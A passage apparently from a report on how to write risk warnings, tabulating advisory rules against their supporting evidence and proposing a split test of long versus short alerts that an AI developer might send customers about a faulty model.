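| State how likely the danger is | Laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn |
| Limit false alarms | Conflicting studies of tornado warnings |
| Withhold attack details until a repair is ready | Data on attacks before and after patches |
| Say what people shouldn't stop abruptly | Harm after the pill warning, but the advice itself didn't prevent it |
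| Send a provisional notice first | Reasoning, and the FDA's practice |
| Give separate advice to new, long-term and past users | Reasoning, from risks that differ between these groups |
| Date the danger, set a review date and send an all-clear | Reasoning, and emergency services' practice |
| Offer a tested fallback | Reasoning, and cases in which people had no safe substitute |
| Rate severity on a shared scale | Reasoning |

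Years of use in emergencies show that a format like CAP is workable, but not that people make better decisions because a warning has an expiry time. Some of the rules based on reasoning need a trial more than others. An agency clearly can't check old plans without knowing when the fault began, so the rule to include that information doesn't need an experiment. It is much less obvious whether people read a notice as long as the one for Tern, and a shorter alert with a link might work better.

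An AI developer could cheaply test whether a shorter alert gets more customers to act quickly. It could send a long version to half of its business customers and a short one to the other half, with the same essential advice in both, and count how many check their plans within a day. It would also have to count how many switch the model off without a replacement, because a quick reaction may still do harm.
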